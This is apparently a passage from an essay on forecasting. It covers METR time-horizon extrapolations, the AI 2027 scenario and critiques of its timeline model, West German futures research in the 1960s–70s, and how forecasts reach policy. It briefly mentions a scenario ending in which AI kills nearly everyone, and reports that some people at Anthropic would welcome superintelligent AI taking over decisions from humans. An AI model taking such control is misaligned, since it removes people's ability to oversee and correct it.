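A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2). At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months, until around September 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes about 18 months, until mid-2028.

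The calculation's main assumption is that the pace will hold, but the pace has already changed once. Someone who extended the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have expected a time horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found on its newer, harder tasks. The pace could also fall. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, attributes much of the speed-up to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figure doesn't show a slowdown yet.

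The forecast also depends on what METR measures. Its 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and much of a month's office work has none. A model that succeeds half the time may also be far too unreliable to work alone. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same size anywhere on the thermometer. Going from 27 hours to 54 might be much harder or much easier than going from one hour to two, and a straight line on METR's graph can't show which. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, adds that the tools for measuring AI change as quickly as AI does. Even so, the trend has been a better guide than many experts' intuitions, which lagged even further behind.

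### AI 2027 and its timeline model

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, combined a trend, a simulation and a story in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The story follows a fictional AI company that in March 2027 has an AI that programs better than any human. AI then takes over most of the company's research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

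The group published a timeline model with the story. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's tests "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". One version of the model started from the current time horizon and estimated the horizon a superhuman programmer would need. It also had inputs for how fast horizons were doubling, whether the doublings would speed up and how much AI would accelerate research. The group gave each input a range of values and ran Monte Carlo simulations, as Kahn had done at RAND.

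In the best-known criticism, published in June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal complained that the assumed shape of the model's curve mattered far more than the data, much as Cole had complained about *The Limits to Growth*. In many of the model's runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones take a total of 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months wherever it starts. On such a curve, a model with a one-hour horizon reaches 167 hours in 27 months, and a model with a one-minute horizon gets there less than a year later. With a steady five-month doubling, the gap would be about two and a half years.

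Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, accepted some of the corrections but defended the idea of an accelerating curve. An AI that can do any task a person can, however long, has no finite time horizon. If such an AI ever exists, horizons must at some point have grown faster than a steady doubling allows. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins, and the forecast date depends on that.

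In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that predicted when AI would become an "Automated Coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029, well after the scenario's 2027. Three months later he moved it to mid-2028, and in a mid-year update the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again.

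The largest change came in November 2026, in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the author who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at only 50%. The authors also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence was now an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, rather than the time horizon.

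The group pushed its dates back by years and then returned close to the original ones. It deserves credit for revising in public and in both directions. But when a median moves by more than a year in one quarter, any single date understates the uncertainty. Anyone who scores the group later should score each version separately, so that its members can't just point to whichever one turned out best.

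### Scoring a warning

Seefried doesn't score *The Limits to Growth* because people may act on a warning and change the outcome. The same reason applies to *AI 2027*, which is partly a warning forecast. If an engineer warns that a bridge will fall and the city then strengthens it, the engineer isn't proved wrong because the bridge is still standing.

That defence works only if people did what the forecaster said was needed to prevent the disaster. *The Limits to Growth* argued that only an end to growth would prevent collapse, and its model runs with milder changes still ended in one. Governments passed environmental laws after 1972, but the world's population and output kept growing. If growth continues until 2100 without a collapse, the book's defenders will find it hard to argue that the warning prevented one.

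Much of an AI scenario also concerns things that a warning could hardly have changed in time, such as test scores, company revenues and spending on computers over the next few months. People can score these claims as Albright's panel scored Kahn and Wiener's, and more easily if they include numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own predictions about 2025 and found that progress had been slower than they expected. No AI company is known to have slowed down that year because of *AI 2027*, so their score is fair.

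The Automated Coder is harder to score, because its definition depends on whether a company would give up its engineers or its AI if it had to choose. Outsiders can count the engineers, but a company may keep them long after the AI has become more valuable to it. A claim that AI has doubled the speed of research has a similar weakness, because someone must estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI.

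Nobody can score the two endings against each other. If companies slow down and no disaster follows, some people will say that the slowdown prevented it and others that there was never any danger. If the catastrophic ending comes true, hardly anyone will be alive to record it. People can score the November forecast if no slowdown occurs, but if one does, they will need to know what the group meant by "substantial", which the group would have to define before the end of 2027.

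## Turning forecasts into government policy

A minister can know when something will happen and still not know what to do about it. In the late 1960s the West German government hired futures researchers to help it decide, but they left many of its officials disappointed and annoyed. Seefried used the officials' files to work out what went wrong.

### The Berlin Centre and its warning system

A group of academics founded the Berlin Centre for Futures Research in February 1968. Its first chairman, Heinz Hermann Koelle, was an aerospace engineer who had worked in the United States with the rocket designer Wernher von Braun and become a director at NASA. He had helped develop systems engineering for the Apollo programme, and he thought it would also work on a society. About a third of the Centre's members were engineers, and only one in twenty was a social scientist. Robert Jungk was a co-founder,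 but Koelle's computer models soon dominated.

The Centre had no basic funding, so it depended on contracts and offered to model almost anything, from traffic and energy supply to a world government. Koelle designed a model to measure the progress of civilisation worldwide, using 81 indicators in eight areas, including morality.

The Centre's best customer was the West German government in Bonn. Willy Brandt's government, which took office in 1969, turned the small planning staff in the chancellor's office into a full department. Horst Ehmke, the minister in charge, wanted planning to cover every policy field and look five to fifteen years ahead. In early 1970 Koelle spoke to a group of officials working on government reform. Their chairman, Adolf Theis, concluded that nobody else in West Germany was doing anything like the Centre's work.

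Koelle had offered to show them BESI, the Berlin Simulation Model, which was meant to warn a city of trouble ahead. Researchers would divide the city's condition into sectors, divide each sector into components, and choose indicators for each component. Politicians would then set a target for each indicator, a date for reaching it and a threshold. The computer would warn them when an indicator was about to cross its threshold, and would simulate the possible effects of a planned decision.

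Suppose a city wants no more than 20,000 families waiting for a flat, and the model projects 25,000. The computer gives a warning, and officials can test a building programme on the model before they pay for it. But the new flats may have to replace a park, and officials can't use the model to judge whether that is worth it unless someone has already assigned the park a numerical value.

Koelle expected politicians to supply such numbers. He thought his team could even break the mayor's policy statement into variables and feed them into the model. But politicians often keep these statements vague so that coalition partners with different priorities can support them. BESI never got beyond its pilot phase. The city government and the federal reform group, which funded it, withdrew their money in stages in 1972 and 1974.

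### Observing the ministries

In April 1971 the Centre won its largest federal commission, a study of how computers could help the government plan. The project, called PLABUND, brought in two million marks, or about two and a half million including follow-up contracts. Two parts dealt with energy and transport. A third, known as EIPE, was supposed to connect them and lay the foundations for an information system shared by all the ministries.

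The Centre first planned to ask officials about their goals and simulate the effects of different decisions. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who advised the reform group, wanted something narrower and easier to handle. The Centre and the Chancellery then agreed to find out only what officials assumed about the world when they prepared decisions. This was reasonable to study because a minister chooses among the options that reach his desk, and the assumptions of people several levels below him help determine those options.

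Two political scientists, a sociologist and a business graduate worked as assistant officials in four ministries for about three months. They were to observe, interview their colleagues and sort what they learned into a filing system.

Officials resisted almost at once. One section of the Chancellery complained that the researchers knew so little about administration that civil servants would have to do the real work. Many probably also saw a threat, because a record of how much freedom each official had could help the leadership reduce it. The Centre complained that officials were keeping their background knowledge to themselves. Even Theis found the Centre's texts hard to understand. In 1973 a member of the reform group said the Centre would probably just keep restating the government's ideas in its own "inflated" language.

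The reform group now put its effort into a study by the consultancy McKinsey, which it considered more pragmatic. McKinsey developed a procedure for the agriculture ministry that linked programme planning to budget planning, and the government put it into practice. Ministries have to draw up budgets anyway, so McKinsey was improving something officials already did. In May 1973 officials decided to offer the Centre a contract to wind up EIPE, and they found nothing in the final report that they could apply directly.

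The transport part went better. The official responsible for it praised the report's advice on method, and the ministry used the Centre's scheme of goals when it updated the national transport plan. But his superior doubted that the Centre was the right team to develop the models further.

### Why the advice failed

Seefried finds several causes in the Centre's approach and in its relations with officials. Politicians expected too much of futures research, and the researchers overestimated what they could do. The Centre claimed competence in every field, so it was always competing with specialists. It took its jargon from cybernetics, perhaps to set itself apart from civil servants and consultants, but most senior officials were lawyers and couldn't understand it, so they couldn't use the Centre's work.

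The deepest problem was Koelle's belief that a model could capture political decisions completely and in numbers. Seefried points out in her 2017 lecture that such decisions depend on many factors that people don't always state openly. For example, a minister who opposes a plan because it would help a rival is unlikely to tell a researcher so.

Other causes were outside the Centre's control. Ministers feared that the Chancellery's plans would reduce their influence, and people in the cabinet joked that its planning department was a child's steam engine. Helmut Schmidt, the finance minister, stopped the department from coordinating its plans directly with the budget, and Ehmke had to move to another ministry in 1972. Money for reforms had been short since 1971. After the oil crisis the government had to distribute cuts, and the planning system did not help with that.

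The Centre's own approach probably mattered more than its bad luck. Officials ended EIPE several months before the oil crisis. They still hired McKinsey in the same political climate, so they had not lost interest in outside advice.

Another institute had failed in a similar way while Ehmke was still powerful. The Chancellery paid the Study Group for Systems Research in Heidelberg more than 1.1 million marks between 1968 and 1971, mainly to analyse how the office worked. The group delivered ten volumes, but officials complained that its advice about their telephone system amounted to telling them that new technology existed. Helmut Krauch, the group's coordinator, told *Der Spiegel* that it was hard to work with old-fashioned lawyers.

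Officials liked some forecasts, including one that turned out to be wrong. In 1970 Prognos told the Chancellery to expect economic growth of 4.4% a year for the next ten to fifteen years. It also recommended that the government employ full-time expert advisers. Seefried suspects this proposal was partly self-interested. The planning department found many useful ideas in the study, though it wanted more alternatives. A recession that Prognos had failed to predict soon made the forecast obsolete. Officials can tell whether advice is clear long before they can tell whether it is right, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of a forecaster's accuracy.

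### Smaller claims, and more people

The Centre learned from its failures. In a 1975 policy paper, its new deputy chairman, the sociologist Rainer Mackensen, wrote that futures research should prepare public decisions in the interests of the population. He cared more about helping people cope with their lives than about showing off technical ability. For a project on leisure, the Centre wrote three short stories about how employees might spend their free time.

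By then the Centre's customers were losing interest, and it had to dismiss half its staff in 1975. When a supporter wrote to suggest turning it into a national clearing house for ideas about the future, an official at the research ministry noted on the letter that there were already rather too many of those.

The research ministry had become more careful too. In 1978 the economics minister warned against delaying automation to save jobs, and the trade unions protested. The cabinet wanted expert studies to calm the argument. The research ministry invited twelve institutes to bid and hired two competing teams, one from the Ifo economic research institute and the other from Prognos, working with a British consultancy.

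Both teams reported in 1980 that there would be too few jobs in the first half of the decade, and unemployment did rise steeply. Hiring two teams protects a government against mistakes that only one makes, but not against mistakes they share. It also doesn't stop the government from choosing which findings to emphasise. Ministers played down the forecast job shortage and stressed that workers would need more training and should adapt to new technology.

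Jungk had meanwhile given up on advising governments and wanted people to design their own future "from below", as Seefried puts it. He and his colleague Norbert Müllert developed the future workshop, which mostly dealt with local questions. Participants first say what is wrong with their situation, then imagine what they would like instead, and finally look for practical steps towards it.

Seefried wonders whether the West German institutes moved too far towards workshops, which can show what residents want from a new road but not how much traffic to expect. Protest groups were already campaigning for ecology and participation, and sociologists were studying the present, so futurists had little to add once they stopped thinking about the future.

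### Who pays for AI forecasts

The Berlin Centre depended on a few government offices, and it shrank when they stopped buying. AI forecasters have a wider range of backers.

RAND still gets most of its income from US government agencies. It works on AI policy and runs a forecasting programme that collects predictions from many people on questions that interest policymakers. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. RAND had far more influence here than Koelle ever had, but it didn't last, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

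Open Philanthropy has also been the main funder of the Forecasting Research Institute. No government is known to have based a major decision on the institute's forecasts. The AI Futures Project relies on donations and grants. Vice President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read its scenario, *AI 2027*. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause AI development if things went wrong, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The scenario was meant to make leaders more cautious about an arms race, but Vance doubted that a pause would work because of that race.

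Governments also fund forecasts jointly. In 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*. It describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or speeds up, and treats all of them as plausible. Futurists learned to be this modest about prediction in the 1970s. A range that wide can hardly be wrong, but it gives officials little help in deciding how much to spend on retraining workers.

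The *International AI Safety Report* began with a summit of governments in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, Britain pays for its secretariat, and about thirty countries have nominated experts to advise on it. It summarises the evidence and avoids recommending policies. The first full edition came out days before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which concentrated largely on investment and whose closing declaration the United States and Britain refused to sign. The report had little effect there, and bad communication doesn't explain why, since officials had asked for it and could read it easily.

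### Forecasting one's own product

The biggest difference from Koelle's time is that the companies building AI also forecast it. In a March 2025 document, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. Both requests would look more justified the more the government believed the forecast.

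Some West German forecasters also had a stake in their forecasts, including the reactor developer Wolf Häfele, but Koelle was not selling what he forecast. An AI company can also help make its own forecast come true, because investors who believe the forecast provide the money to build the system.

Forecasters with a stake in the answer can still be right. The leaders of AI companies came closer than most experts in Benjamin Todd's comparison, and they know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't. The Berlin Centre never had such inside knowledge of the subjects it modelled. A government that ignored these leaders would lose some of its best information. It can check part of what they say, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, whose staff test new models themselves.

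Charitable funding doesn't completely remove the problem. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no evidence that this has changed any forecast, but a government that wants independent advice should ask about it.

### Handing decisions to AI

Technocracy is government that treats political choices as technical problems for experts to solve. Koelle's models were quite technocratic. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about a stronger version of technocracy, in which the expert would be a machine.

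Axios reported that some people at Anthropic expect superintelligent AI to take over decisions from humans, and would often welcome it. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta said that people should stay in charge. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that drives a car is very different from one that governs a society. Axios stood by its report.

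This is weak evidence that any company plans to put AI in charge. Some of Anthropic's employees hold these views, but its chief executive rejects them, and Altman and Wang run competing businesses. Amodei's distinction is more interesting because Koelle relied on a similar one. In Koelle's system, politicians would set the goals and the computer would only work out how to reach them.

The distinction works well for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and legislators have already written the traffic laws. It works less well for an AI that allocates hospital beds, because that task includes deciding whose need counts for more. BESI had the same difficulty with the flats and the park. Koelle's diagram of a modern decision process showed the state, its wishes and the flow of data, but left out citizens.

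We can't conclude from this history that AI would govern badly. BESI failed partly because its designers couldn't model a city, which a much more capable system might be able to do. But even with a perfect forecast of what each policy would do, people would still have to decide which result they should want, and they would still need a way to remove a decision-maker they had come to oppose.

### Experts and voters

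Governments have good reason to listen to forecasters anyway. A law can easily take two years to pass. If METR's latest doubling time held for that long, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold before the law passed. The trend may not last, but legislators who ignore it are in effect assuming that AI will stay much as it is. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with rules mainly for particular uses of AI. Chatbots spread during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models.

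The democratic objection is that voters can't easily check a forecast or remove the people who made it, and that a government can use experts to make its own choice look necessary. West Germany's argument over nuclear power gives this objection some support. In 1975 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told a committee advising the research ministry that he saw no compelling reason to oppose the government's reactor programme. He added, as a personal view, that the country might avoid a period of dependence on nuclear power if its energy production grew very little.

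An industrialist on the committee objected that the chancellor had already decided, and that such remarks ruined the paper. The committee later adopted von Weizsäcker's recommendations, but cut a sentence that said the state had no duty to keep energy cheap. When von Weizsäcker proposed a commission of scientists from both sides, Schmidt, by then chancellor, refused because this might suggest the government had doubts. Seefried concludes that the committee mainly wanted von Weizsäcker to legitimise a decision the government had already made. His advice still had some effect, since the government gave energy saving a higher priority.

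The public can take part more directly, but it matters who acts on their suggestions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic decided what to do with those rules, whereas people in Jungk's workshops could carry out at least some of their ideas themselves.

In 1979, the West German parliament set up a commission on nuclear power made up of politicians and experts. The commission worked out four possible paths for the country's energy supply, two with nuclear power and two without, which left the choice to elected politicians. Those politicians could also ignore the commission's findings, and the government that took office in 1982 did not pursue them.
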